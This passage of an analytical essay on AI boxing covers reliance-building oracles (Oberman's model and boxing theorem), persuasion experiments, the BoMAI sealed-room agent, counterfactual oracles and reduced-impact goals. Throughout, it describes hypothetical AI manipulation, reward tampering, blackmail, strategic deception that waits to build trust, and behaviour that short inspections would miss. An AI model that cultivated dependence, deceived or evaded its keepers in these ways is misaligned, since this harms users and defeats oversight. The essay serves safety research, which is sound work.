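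For other questions, checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. To confirm that a chess move is the best available, a player has to analyse the alternatives, which is the same work as choosing the move. Advice about strategy is often like this. If a government raises taxes on an AI's advice and the economy grows, the government still doesn't know whether a different policy would have done better.

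Alice could insist on designs made from parts she understands, with a reason for each part, and refuse to build anything she cannot follow. She would then have to give up some of the AI's best ideas. How many depends on how often humans can understand an invention that no human could have found, a possibility the argument leaves out. Undergraduates, for example, learn physics that took exceptional people decades to discover. The premise about checking is therefore too strong as a general claim. It is most plausible for designs such as a molecular machine with billions of interacting parts, which may have no short explanation.

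The AI would also have difficulty making a hidden function work, because it cannot run tests in the outside world. It would depend on Alice's reports of what happened when she built earlier versions, and she could withhold them.

People's ability to check advice in conversation seems to depend on what they already know. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with an AI. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for, right or wrong. The first conversation was about a question the student had answered confidently. When the AI disagreed with the student in that conversation, it won the student over 84 per cent of the time if it was right and 57 per cent if it was wrong. On questions the students were unsure about,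 the AI was no more persuasive when it was right. Alice would be closer to the unsure students, because she consults the AI about things she doesn't know.

### A model in which reliance grows

Alice follows the AI's instructions because of her job. Other people might follow its advice out of habit, even though they are free to ignore it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later he follows them turn by turn and could not find the way alone. His goals haven't changed, but he has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

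Oberman models this with two equations. Let $x_t$ be the state of the person's affairs in round $t$, and let $m_t$ be the oracle's message. The next state is $y$ with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon_t)\,T_0(y \mid x_t) + \varepsilon_t\,D(y \mid x_t, m_t)$$

where $T_0$ gives the probabilities of each next state if the person does what they would have done anyway, and $D$ gives them if the person does what the message directs. The weight $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of behaviour that follows the advice. (It is unrelated to the small number $\varepsilon$ in the earlier inequality about achievable utility.) At $\varepsilon_t = 0$ the advice has no effect, and at $\varepsilon_t = 1$ the oracle acts through the person directly.

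The second equation describes how reliance changes:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\eta(m_t)$ measures how much a message builds reliance, and $\delta$ is the rate at which reliance fades. Flattering or engaging messages have a high $\eta$. The factor $(1-\varepsilon_t)$ slows growth as less independent behaviour remains.

Suppose reliance starts at zero and every message has $\eta = 0.05$. Without decay, reliance after $t$ rounds is $1 - 0.95^t$, which approaches 1. If reliance also decays at a rate of $\delta = 0.05$, it settles at $\eta/(\eta+\delta) = 0.5$.

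| Rounds | Reliance without decay | Reliance with a decay of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

If the oracle stops building reliance, the existing reliance halves about every 13 or 14 rounds at a decay rate of 0.05, and stays constant without decay.

The second equation omits the quality of the advice, so a flattering oracle that is always wrong gains influence as fast as one that is always right. Oberman left quality out because he wants guarantees that hold in the worst case. This omission also means that the model cannot predict how fast a particular person's reliance will grow.

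### When an oracle gains by building reliance

Oberman's oracle is rewarded only by the user's approval in each round and has no interest in escape or the wider world. Each round it can send a plain answer, which is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance, or a message that builds reliance but is slightly less useful and so lowers immediate approval by $c$. Oberman assumes that people who rely on the oracle second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher, so reliance adds $\alpha\varepsilon_t$ to its reward in every round.

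A reliance-building message is an investment. Sent to a user with no reliance, it costs $c$ now and raises reliance by $\eta$ from the next round on, which is worth $\alpha\eta$ in that round and a little less in each later one as reliance fades. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the total gain is $\gamma\alpha\eta/(1-\gamma(1-\delta))$. This exceeds the cost when

$$\gamma > \gamma^* = \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c\,(1-\delta)}$$

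An oracle less patient than $\gamma^*$ does best to give plain answers for ever. Without decay, an oracle more patient than $\gamma^*$ does best to build reliance at the start and then stop, because each further message has less independent behaviour to convert. It stops once reliance reaches

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = 1 - \frac{c\,(1-\gamma)}{\alpha\eta\gamma}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and both $c$ and $\eta$ at 0.1, the threshold $\gamma^*$ is 0.5:

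| Oracle's discount factor | Rounds it spends building reliance | Final reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 2 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 21 | 89% |
| 0.99 | 44 | 99% |

By round 45, the oracle would control nearly everything the person does, although an observer who saw it give only plain answers from then on might think it was showing restraint.

The length of the relationship matters in the same way as patience. Suppose that reliance grows more slowly, with $\eta = 0.01$, that $\gamma$ is 0.95, and that the user's reliance resets to zero after every session. A reliance-building message at the start of a session lowers approval by 0.1. In a 15-round session, the extra approval in the remaining 14 rounds is worth about 0.097, which is too little to make up for that loss. In a 16-round session it is worth about 0.102, so the best policy is to send the message.

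This change is small, because in the 16-round session the oracle sends just one reliance-building message, which raises reliance to 1 per cent until the reset. If the relationship never ended, the same oracle would send 64 such messages and reliance would reach about 47 per cent. The example is more useful as a warning about testing, because inspectors who tried the oracle in 15-round sessions would see only plain, helpful answers, which would tell them little about its behaviour as a permanent assistant. Plain answers are the oracle's best policy in short sessions, so it would not have to recognise the test or hide anything from the inspectors.

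### Why one inspection before deployment is not enough

Oberman uses these results to prove what he calls the boxing theorem. It concerns a static box, which inspectors check once before anyone uses it. They confirm that the user's reliance starts below some ceiling. They also require that no message change the probability of any outcome of the next step by more than the current value of $\varepsilon_t$. The theorem has three parts:

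- Every possible message passes the test. The person follows the advice only with probability $\varepsilon_t$, so no message can shift any probability by more than that.
- If the oracle is patient enough, and reliance doesn't decay, its best policy pushes reliance up to at least $\hat{\varepsilon}$, however low the inspectors found it.
- No limit on the loss follows from the starting level of reliance alone. For any loss short of everything, some oracle is patient enough to exceed it.

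Oberman measures the loss by what a person can still guarantee for themselves, whatever the oracle says. In his simplest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task they value at 1 and an easy one they value at 0. Without the oracle, they always choose the hard task. If the oracle pushes them towards the easy one, then at a reliance of 0.4 they can guarantee only 0.6 per round. The guarantee is just as low if the oracle always recommends the hard task. The person then loses nothing in practice, but they could not resist if the oracle started recommending the easy one.

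The part of the theorem about the test is close to true by definition, since the limit rises along with the influence it is meant to restrain. Few regulators would choose such a rule. A fixed limit would be stricter, but it would still miss messages that build reliance without changing what the person does next. An assistant that praises a driver for the route he has already chosen doesn't change his journey, but it may make him more willing to follow its directions the next day. A fixed limit would catch the oracle only when it used its influence, and only if someone was still measuring, which would require continuous monitoring rather than a single inspection.

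### Why a small limit per step can be empty

A fixed limit on influence may also promise less than it seems to. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per round, the most value there is to lose is $1/(1-\gamma)$. Oberman shows that a person who keeps following their own best plan, under an influence of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, loses no more than

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The denominator is squared because every round can divert the person, with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and a diversion can lose them all the value from that point on. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula gives $0.01/(1-0.99)^2 = 100$, which is also the most the person could lose, so a limit of 1 per cent guarantees nothing here. The bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $1-\gamma$. A limit of 0.1 per cent would hold the loss to 10.

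The actual loss depends heavily on whether people can undo their mistakes. In the example of hard and easy tasks, each round is a fresh choice, so an influence of 1 per cent causes a loss of only 1 out of 100. Oberman also describes a world with a trap, a state worth nothing that the person can never leave. If the oracle always steers towards the trap with an influence of 1 per cent, the expected loss is about 50 out of 100. Keepers who can limit only some of an AI's influence should therefore start with its advice on irreversible decisions.

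### Caps and resets

One safeguard that gives some protection in the model is a cap that keeps $\varepsilon_t$ below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. Somebody outside the relationship has to enforce it. A hospital could do this by hiding the AI's recommendation from its doctors in 30 per cent of cases, chosen at random, so that at most 70 per cent of decisions could follow the advice directly. The cap limits how far the person's guarantee can fall, though the general bound above is often too loose to be useful. In the two-task example, a cap of 0.7 still lets the person guarantee 0.3 per round.

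A cap may not remove the oracle's reason for building reliance, because below the cap, doing so can benefit the oracle as much as before. Resets do remove that reason if they are frequent enough. The oracle then never gains enough from a reliance-building message to make up for what it gives up by sending it, so its best policy is to answer plainly. But resets don't limit how much influence the oracle could gain within a session, so they give little protection against an oracle that builds reliance for some other reason.

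The safe session length also depends on how quickly the AI can win people over. In the earlier example, where $\eta$ is 0.01, sessions of up to 15 rounds are safe. If $\eta$ is 0.3 and nothing else changes, the oracle gains by building reliance even in a two-round session, since a loss of 0.1 is followed by extra approval worth 0.285 in the next round. A superintelligence would presumably win people over much faster than present systems do, so keepers might have to reset the relationship after every message.

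It is also unclear what a real reset would consist of. Oberman describes it as wiping memory, but the reliance belongs to the person, who remembers yesterday's conversation even if the AI does not. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, provide some evidence that this matters. They had 992 people discuss relationship problems with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some of the AIs received summaries of the earlier conversations or of a survey about the person, while one group's AI kept nothing from one day to the next. Changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed came more from repeated exposure than from personalisation. Keepers who wanted to reset reliance would probably have to replace the person who reads the answers, or leave gaps long enough for the habit to fade. (They might instead give the AI no stake in later sessions, but that changes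 the AI's goals rather than the relationship.)

Neither safeguard recovers what the person has already lost. If an adviser with 1 per cent influence steers towards a trap every round, the person has about a 63 per cent chance of falling in by round 100, and lowering the adviser's influence afterwards doesn't get them out. Oberman calls this loss displacement and counts it separately from the weaker guarantee that comes with high reliance. The model also leaves out the loss of skill. A reset might make the driver willing to choose his own route again, but it wouldn't restore his knowledge of the roads.

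However, a long period of dependence need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They argue that the loss becomes permanent only if people lose these safeguards too. In Oberman's terms, a company with a reliance of 0.9 is in far less danger if it can still switch to another adviser and has staff who know how to run the plant.

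### How much a fully trusted adviser could achieve

Oberman proves that as reliance approaches 1, the value the oracle can achieve approaches that of an agent acting directly through the person. The gap in value is at most $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reliance. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reliance of 99 per cent, this bound is 1 out of a possible 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 1 out of a possible 100 only if reliance is at least 99.99 per cent.

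The comparison is with an agent that has only the advised person's powers, not with a free superintelligence. An AI that completely controls a filing clerk can do what the clerk can do, which may include sending damaging letters but not building a factory. A boxed AI could achieve almost everything a free one could only if its followers together had enough money, authority or technical ability to carry out its plans. An AI that advises a head of government or a million engineers comes much closer to meeting this condition than one that advises a single guard. The model covers one relationship at a time, so it doesn't describe how influence over many people would add up.

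Oberman's oracle also gets people to rely on it because this wins approval, and it has no plan for using the influence it gains. An AI with goals in the outside world would have a stronger motive, because it could use that influence to pursue them. It might get people to rely on it even if nobody rated its answers.

### What the model leaves out

The result that more reliance never reduces the oracle's power requires Oberman's echo assumption, which is that the oracle can recommend any action the person might take alone. Without this assumption, a compliant user can reduce the oracle's power. For example, if the oracle can only say "do B" but earns approval when the person does A, it would do better with a user who ignores its advice and does A. The assumption is realistic for an AI that can write any text, but much less so for one that chooses from a menu of ten answers.

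In the model, people either obey a message or act as if they had never read it. Real people often use advice to form their own plans. A driver whose assistant tells him to leave the motorway might infer that there is traffic ahead and pick a different detour. Oberman notes that ignoring this can only overstate the loss in what a person can guarantee, because someone who reads the messages can still disregard them. But that guarantee assumes the person chooses well, and someone who draws a false conclusion from a misleading message may end up worse off than if they had never read it.

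A single number for how much people rely on an AI doesn't show which decisions they let it make. One doctor may accept every dose an AI calculates but never let it decide whether to operate, while another lets it make that decision but calculates the doses herself. Even if both doctors follow the AI in the same share of cases, it has far more power over the second doctor's patients. To know what a boxed AI could achieve, its keepers would need to measure reliance separately for the decisions with the largest consequences.

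The model also assumes that people's goals stay fixed. It measures every loss against what the person wanted at the start, and it does not cover an adviser that changes what they want. A person whose goals had changed in this way might feel no loss, and a cap on how often they follow advice would not protect them if their own choices served the AI's purposes. Oberman leaves this case to later work, so the model may underestimate how much influence an adviser could gain.

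### Does reliance on AI grow with use?

The experiments by Jones and colleagues are the most direct test so far of whether people follow an AI's advice more as they use it. Each student had five short conversations with the AI. In the first four it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth it argued against the student's answer, and the researchers recorded how often the student switched. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

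| AI's record in the first four conversations | Unsure student, feedback | Unsure student, no feedback | Confident student, feedback | Confident student, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

About 40 per cent of the unsure students would have switched by chance. The confident students had the right answer, so with them the AI always argued for something false. The difference between 38 and 48 per cent was too small to distinguish from chance.

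Reliance was high from the beginning in these results, which does not fit a model in which it starts near zero and grows with every use. Without feedback, it showed no systematic change across the conversations, whether the AI was reliable or not. With feedback, the persuasiveness of the AI that was always right rose from 80 to 95 per cent over the first four conversations, while that of the AI that was always wrong fell from 56 to 35 per cent. Reliance responded to evidence about accuracy, which Oberman's second equation leaves out.

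That is reassuring about an AI that makes mistakes people can see, but worrying about one that waits for an important question before misleading them. An AI that gave four correct answers could talk two-thirds of the confident students out of a correct belief on the fifth question, provided that they had seen proof of its record. The feedback that protects people from an incompetent adviser also builds the reputation of a deceptive one that waits. Students who noticed that the AI kept making errors rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations, although the researchers had instructed the AI to mislead them.

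The conversations in the first experiment lasted just over a minute on average, and the AI, GPT-4.5, was trying to win individual arguments rather than to make the students dependent on it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how reliance would develop over months with a system that tried to increase it. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that the AI's style affects whether people want its advice. The gap between people's inclination to consult AI and their inclination to consult close friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, among those who talked to a flattering AI than among those who talked to a neutral one. This difference appeared early and persisted, and it came mostly from feeling understood rather than from greater certainty. The result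 supports the idea that some messages build reliance more than others, but it does not show that reliance grows steadily.

Longer-term evidence comes mainly from observing people who chose how much to use AI, so cause and effect are hard to separate. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who used generative AI more often in daily life relied more on its advice in an experiment. Frequent use may have increased their trust, or they may have used AI more because they already trusted it. A study by the AI company Anthropic found a similar pattern among users of its programming agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent work without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more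 autonomy. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. They seem to have changed how they supervised it rather than followed it blindly. The agent also improved over the period, so some of the extra trust may have been justified.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that a conversation might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. In some conversations, for example, users asked for word-for-word scripts for romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became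 more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though different people may have been submitting ratings by the end.

Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This may contradict Oberman's assumption that building reliance loses the oracle some approval at first. If flattering or controlling replies earn more approval immediately, that loss, $c$, is zero or negative, and the threshold of patience disappears. Even an oracle that optimized only for approval of its current message would then have an incentive to send such replies, and shortening sessions would not remove it. The finding doesn't establish this, because users may have liked those conversations for other reasons, and a reply that might distort someone's judgement need not make them more reliant.

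None of this gives a reliable estimate of how fast reliance grows or fades. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time while recognising its flaws, but points out that such studies rarely measure whether people can still reason well without the AI. A better test of Oberman's model would randomly assign people to use an adviser for different lengths of time over several months, and occasionally give them advice the researchers know is wrong. The researchers would then remove the adviser and measure how well people manage alone.

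## AI systems designed to want nothing outside the box

Researchers have proposed several designs for an AI that would want nothing outside its box. The inequality $V(\text{boxed}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,V(\text{free})$ holds for such an AI, but it is no longer a cause for concern, because the AI has nothing to gain from getting out. These proposals challenge only the premise that the AI's goals mostly concern the outside world and the long run, not the other three premises.

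*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) contains the most detailed proposal. It starts from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. A powerful enough system could earn that reward without doing the intended task, by taking control of whatever issues the reward and neutralising anyone who might interfere. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is the correct behaviour for a reward maximiser, so patching loopholes one at a time won't prevent it. Their alternative is BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that is "myopic" because it looks no further ahead than the end of its current session.

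### The sealed room

A human operator enters the room containing the computer, and the door locks. BoMAI prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode consists of a fixed number of these exchanges, or steps. The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but the computer ends the episode before the door opens and enters a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and begins it.

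BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise its total reward in the current episode. Its actions cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it is designed to maximise.

Suppose an episode has ten steps, and BoMAI can earn a total reward of 8 by doing its task. If it controlled its own rewards, it could earn the full 10 in each of the next hundred episodes.

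| Plan | Reward now | Reward over the next 100 episodes | Value to BoMAI | Value to an agent that counts later reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 8 | 800 | 8 | 808 |
| Do the task and talk the operator into rigging later rewards | 8 | 1,000 | 8 | 1,008 |
| Send the operator out early to rig later rewards | 5 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,005 |

The agent that counts later reward would give up 3 points now to gain 200 later, but BoMAI would not give up any. However, BoMAI is indifferent between the plans worth 8, and its algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily, so its goal does not rule out the rigging. Still, seizing power probably takes a long series of well-chosen steps, and an agent that picks arbitrarily among equally good options is unlikely to choose all of them.

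BoMAI still needs a physical box. If it could send a radio signal during the episode, it might recruit somebody to break in and raise its current reward, which would make power outside the box useful to it again. Cohen and colleagues therefore sketch an elaborate box, which they consider well within the budget of a nation or a large company. The operator is confined with the machine, because a manipulated operator could otherwise signal to someone outside. The operator sits in a glass chamber surrounded by two layers of near-vacuum and two of concrete, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up everything inside, including the operator. They also consider neutrino detectors that track the operator's movements, but dismiss them because a typical person blocks about one neutrino every few years.

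### How the agent learns to ignore the outside

BoMAI must also predict that power outside the box is useless to it. It starts with a vast collection of world-models, programs that predict the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. It gives each model a starting weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. At the start of each episode, it plans with the model that is then most probable.

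An agent's evidence may fit a dangerous model of its reward just as well as a safe one. In the safe model, the reward is the number the operator enters, while in the dangerous one it is the number that ends up stored in the computer's memory. The two make identical predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent that plans with the dangerous model might try to trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that changes the stored number.

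Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising memory. Each world-model may use only $\ell$ cells of working memory while an episode is running, but has unlimited memory between episodes. A model that treats the outside world as frozen during the episode can leave all the work of updating it until afterwards. The tampering model can't, because it has to work out what the operator will do outside before it can say what the reward was. It therefore needs a larger $\ell$, and the starting weight of a model is proportional to

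$$\beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Ten extra memory cells divide a model's starting weight by 1,024 when $\beta = 0.5$ and by ten billion when $\beta = 0.1$. A program can also store information in its internal states, and doubling the number of states adds as much storage as one more memory cell. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) therefore revises the scheme to penalize extra states too.

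A learner must also try unfamiliar actions, and a powerful AI that experiments freely might do something terrible just to see what happens. BoMAI leaves the experimenting to a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who takes over its actions for whole episodes. The chance of a handover is

$$p_{\text{exp}} = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \text{IG}\}$$

where IG is the information BoMAI expects to gain from watching the mentor for an episode, and $\eta$ is a constant. It asks for help often while it is ignorant and less often as it learns.

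### What the theorems establish

The results on performance assume that the true description of the world and the mentor's true way of acting are both among the hypotheses BoMAI starts with. Cohen and colleagues then prove that the expected sum of $p_{\text{exp}}^2$ over all episodes is finite, so the mentor's share of the work shrinks towards nothing. For example, a handover chance of $1/i$ in episode $i$ would satisfy this condition, and the mentor would then handle about 14 of the first million episodes. BoMAI's predictions about the effects of its own behaviour and the mentor's also become as accurate as possible. It follows that with probability 1,

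$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\left(V_i^{\text{BoMAI}} - V_i^{\text{mentor}}\right) \ge 0$$

where each $V_i$ is the expected reward for episode $i$. In the long run, then, BoMAI earns at least as much as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better, since no human learns everything that their observations could teach them, but they present this as speculation.

The result on ambition needs a definition. A world-model is benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that same episode brought about. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during the episode than the true model does. They then prove that

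$$\lim_{\beta\to 0} P\left(\text{from some episode onwards, BoMAI plans only with benign models}\right) = 1$$

The proof works by elimination. BoMAI's leading model eventually becomes accurate. If the penalty on memory use is harsh enough, then very likely, from some point on, the leading model also never needs more memory than the true model. By assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign would need more, so only benign models are left.

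The assumption about memory is plausible, because tracking a room and the world around it should take more memory than tracking the room alone, but the direct evidence is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that, across ten simulated control tasks, successful agents generally used wider neural networks in more complex environments. For a task with 2 state variables, the network had a layer 20 units wide, while for two tasks with 24 state variables, the layers were 400 and 1,600 units wide. They offer this as a sign that people can test the assumption, and don't claim to have settled it. The data compare unrelated tasks, not the same room with and without its surroundings.

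The theorem also doesn't specify when the safe period begins, and nobody could tell from watching BoMAI whether it had begun. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that before then, the agent would quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it knew enough about the outside to make plans there. This argument is reasonable for an agent that starts out ignorant and never sees the outside. It would be much weaker for a language model, which is trained on text about banks, armies and computer networks before it is confined.

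A harsher penalty also weakens the bound on the mentor's involvement. The true model needs memory too, so lowering $\beta$ reduces its starting weight, which appears in the bound's denominator. A starting weight of $2^{-1000}$ would alone multiply the bound by more than $10^{300}$, so even a finite bound may not reassure the mentor.

Nobody can run BoMAI as written. Its collection of hypotheses must be enormous to be sure of including the truth, so the computer would have to simulate the entire world alongside a great many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "wildly intractable" and hope engineers can carry its safety features over to practical systems, with new analysis to justify them.

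### Can it manipulate the operator?

BoMAI is designed to get its operator to enter high numbers, so it will manipulate the operator if that is easier than solving the problem. Cohen and colleagues accept that it has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They reply that being fooled inside the room is not a catastrophe, so people can find the fault, change the arrangement and try again. For example, they might ask for a solution in one episode and the best argument that it will fail in the next.

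In a nastier case, BoMAI could use blackmail, threatening a disaster outside the box unless the operator gives it maximum reward. Since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call the disaster off. But it can carry out the threat only through the operator, so the threat fails if the operator goes home and does nothing.

I think that reply works against blackmail but is less convincing about persuasion. An operator who has spent hours with a system optimised to win their approval may leave with new beliefs that spread very easily. BoMAI's objective would not depend on whether those beliefs spread, which makes a disaster less likely than if it had aimed at one, but they might spread anyway. Repeated fixes add to the risk, because each one may only shift BoMAI to another kind of manipulation. A second person could watch through a window and end the episode with no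 reward if the operator started behaving strangely, but this helps only if the manipulation is visible.

A smaller problem is that BoMAI gets zero reward for the remaining steps if the operator leaves early. Suppose the operator develops chest pains after three of the ten steps and asks whether to see a doctor. If BoMAI expects 0.8 for each remaining step, an honest "yes" would lose it 5.6 points, so it has an incentive to say no. The operator could remove this incentive by entering a single reward for the whole session, with the session ending when the reward is entered.

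### Would training produce this goal?

BoMAI's goal is written into its algorithm, which searches for the actions with the highest expected reward in the current episode. Developers of today's large neural networks, by contrast, adjust a network until its behaviour gets a high reward, and the network may end up with a different goal that led to the same behaviour in training.

Training within separate episodes would weed out an agent that gives up reward now for power later, because that plan scores only 5 in the table. But an agent that does its task and also prepares to rig later rewards scores 8, the same as an honest one, so training would not favor the honest agent. Episodic training therefore removes one source of long-term ambition without showing that the finished system has none. The theorems don't rule out this possibility, because they assume the agent has the intended goal.

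### What can the operator judge in time?

The operator has to enter the reward before the door opens, so BoMAI earns reward for proposing a cancer treatment that impresses her today, whether or not it turns out to work five years later. She could test the proposal outside and come back, and even a failure would make her harder to fool. After enough rounds, the easiest way to impress her might be to give her a good idea. But this could take very many rounds if BoMAI can produce plausible mistakes faster than she learns to spot them.

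Some tasks need no human judgement. A machine inside the room could make a protein that BoMAI designed, measure how well it binds to a target and enter the reward automatically. Longer episodes would allow longer experiments. Both changes would give BoMAI more to gain from controlling what is in the room and make the room harder to seal.

### An oracle that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer

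Alongside their low-bandwidth oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a counterfactual oracle, which may give long answers. After each answer, a random device determines whether anyone will read it. Nearly always, the keepers shut the oracle down with a reward of 0 and only then read the answer. Perhaps one time in a hundred, the device triggers an erasure. Nobody ever reads that answer, and an automatic system later scores it against what happens in the world.

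Let $F$ be the quantity the keepers ask about, $o$ the oracle's answer, and $I_E$ a number that is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. One suitable reward is

$$R = -I_E\,(F-o)^2$$

The oracle does best by answering with the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. It would get no reward for using its answer to persuade someone to release it, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads the answer.

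The design also removes the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a company will earn 6 if the oracle's forecast stays secret, but publishing the forecast changes its profit to 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published forecasts would forecast 10.5, because $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. The counterfactual oracle would forecast 6, and the company would earn 7.8 if that forecast were published. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on 26 companies of this kind. Its error fell to zero on secret forecasts but not on published ones.

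*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the idea as a pair of parallel worlds. The oracle's reward depends only on the world where no one reads the answer, so it gains nothing by influencing the actual one. This design suits warnings particularly well. For example, city officials who ask how many people the next flood will kill want to know the toll if nobody acts on the forecast, so that they can act to reduce it.

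An oracle that learns only from answers erased before anyone reads them is poorly suited to many questions. After each erasure, the automatic system still has to find out the right answer. If the keepers ask whether a drug works, somebody must test the drug without anyone having read the oracle's answer. Learning is also slow, because if one answer in a hundred is erased, a thousand questions give the oracle only about ten answers to learn from.

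The operators also must not put the same question to a second oracle after the first one's answer is erased, because the first oracle could foresee this and would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. A city whose flood forecast is erased therefore has to go without one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that avoids this loss, in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning. The drawback, presumably, is that the oracle's accuracy then depends on a model of a situation that nobody observes.

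The main weakness is the same as BoMAI's. The oracle is safe if its goal is exactly this reward. If training gives it some other goal, the design doesn't limit what it can write in a long answer, and people will read 99 out of 100 answers.

### Bounded goals and reduced impact

A simpler approach is to give the AI a goal it can finish. Suppose an AI runs a factory with orders to make a million paperclips and places no value on extra ones. Its ordinary plan succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and taking over the world could raise that to 100 per cent at most. If a failed takeover leads to shutdown, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 99 per cent. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, and could reach enough matter to make $10^{30}$ of them, would do better to attempt a takeover whenever the chance of success was above about one in $10^{24}$.

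An AI with a bounded goal has no reason to take desperate gambles, but it might still make backup copies of itself or lock out people who could interrupt production, because each of these reduces the remaining 1 per cent risk of failure. Its designers could ask for only a 95 per cent chance of success. The AI would then have no reason to exceed that threshold, but it might still choose a plan that includes these precautions, since every plan that meets the threshold is equally good.

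Time limits have similar strengths and gaps. An AI that cares only about the next month gains nothing from decades of deception, but it has no reason to avoid harm that begins after that month. It would also plan poorly for a ten-year project. Several limits together are probably better than one, but the same people write all of them, so a plan that nobody foresaw may get around several at once.

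Reduced impact puts the restriction into the goal more directly. The AI maximises something like

$$U_{\text{task}} - \lambda D$$

where $D$ measures how different the world becomes because the AI acted, compared with a world in which it did nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An AI with this goal would use its intelligence to keep its own influence small, and might even resist being let out, since its release would change the world a great deal.

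This approach depends on $D$, which nobody knows how to define well. Any answer that people act on has endless small consequences, so the measure has to ignore most of them and still catch the dangerous ones. Useful acts also have large effects. If $D$ counts everything that follows from curing a patient, the AI might prefer her to die of something else soon afterwards, because that would keep the world closer to how it would have been without the cure. Setting $\lambda$ high enough to prevent all harm might leave an AI that does nothing. Small permitted effects can also add up, as they can when a low-bandwidth oracle answers many questions.

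### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A newer proposal avoids rewarding the AI for actions altogether. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates the probability that a given statement is true. They call it disinterested because its training gives it no reason to prefer one effect of its predictions over another. Earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that already had goals, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train the boxed AI so that it is unlikely to develop any.

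The training data for these predictors distinguish what is true from what somebody said. The sentence "I must not let them switch me off" is recorded as something a certain author wrote on a certain date. The predictor then has to explain why a person would write it, and has no reason to adopt the aim itself. This is meant to keep the predictor from picking up human drives, as language models may when they learn to continue human text.

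The training is also consequence-invariant, meaning no part of it rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of using its predictions. The data are fixed in advance. If people later observe what a forecast led to, they may add that observation to the data for a future model, but may not use it to choose between versions of the current one. The predictor can still forecast the consequences of its own answers, just as it forecasts anything else.

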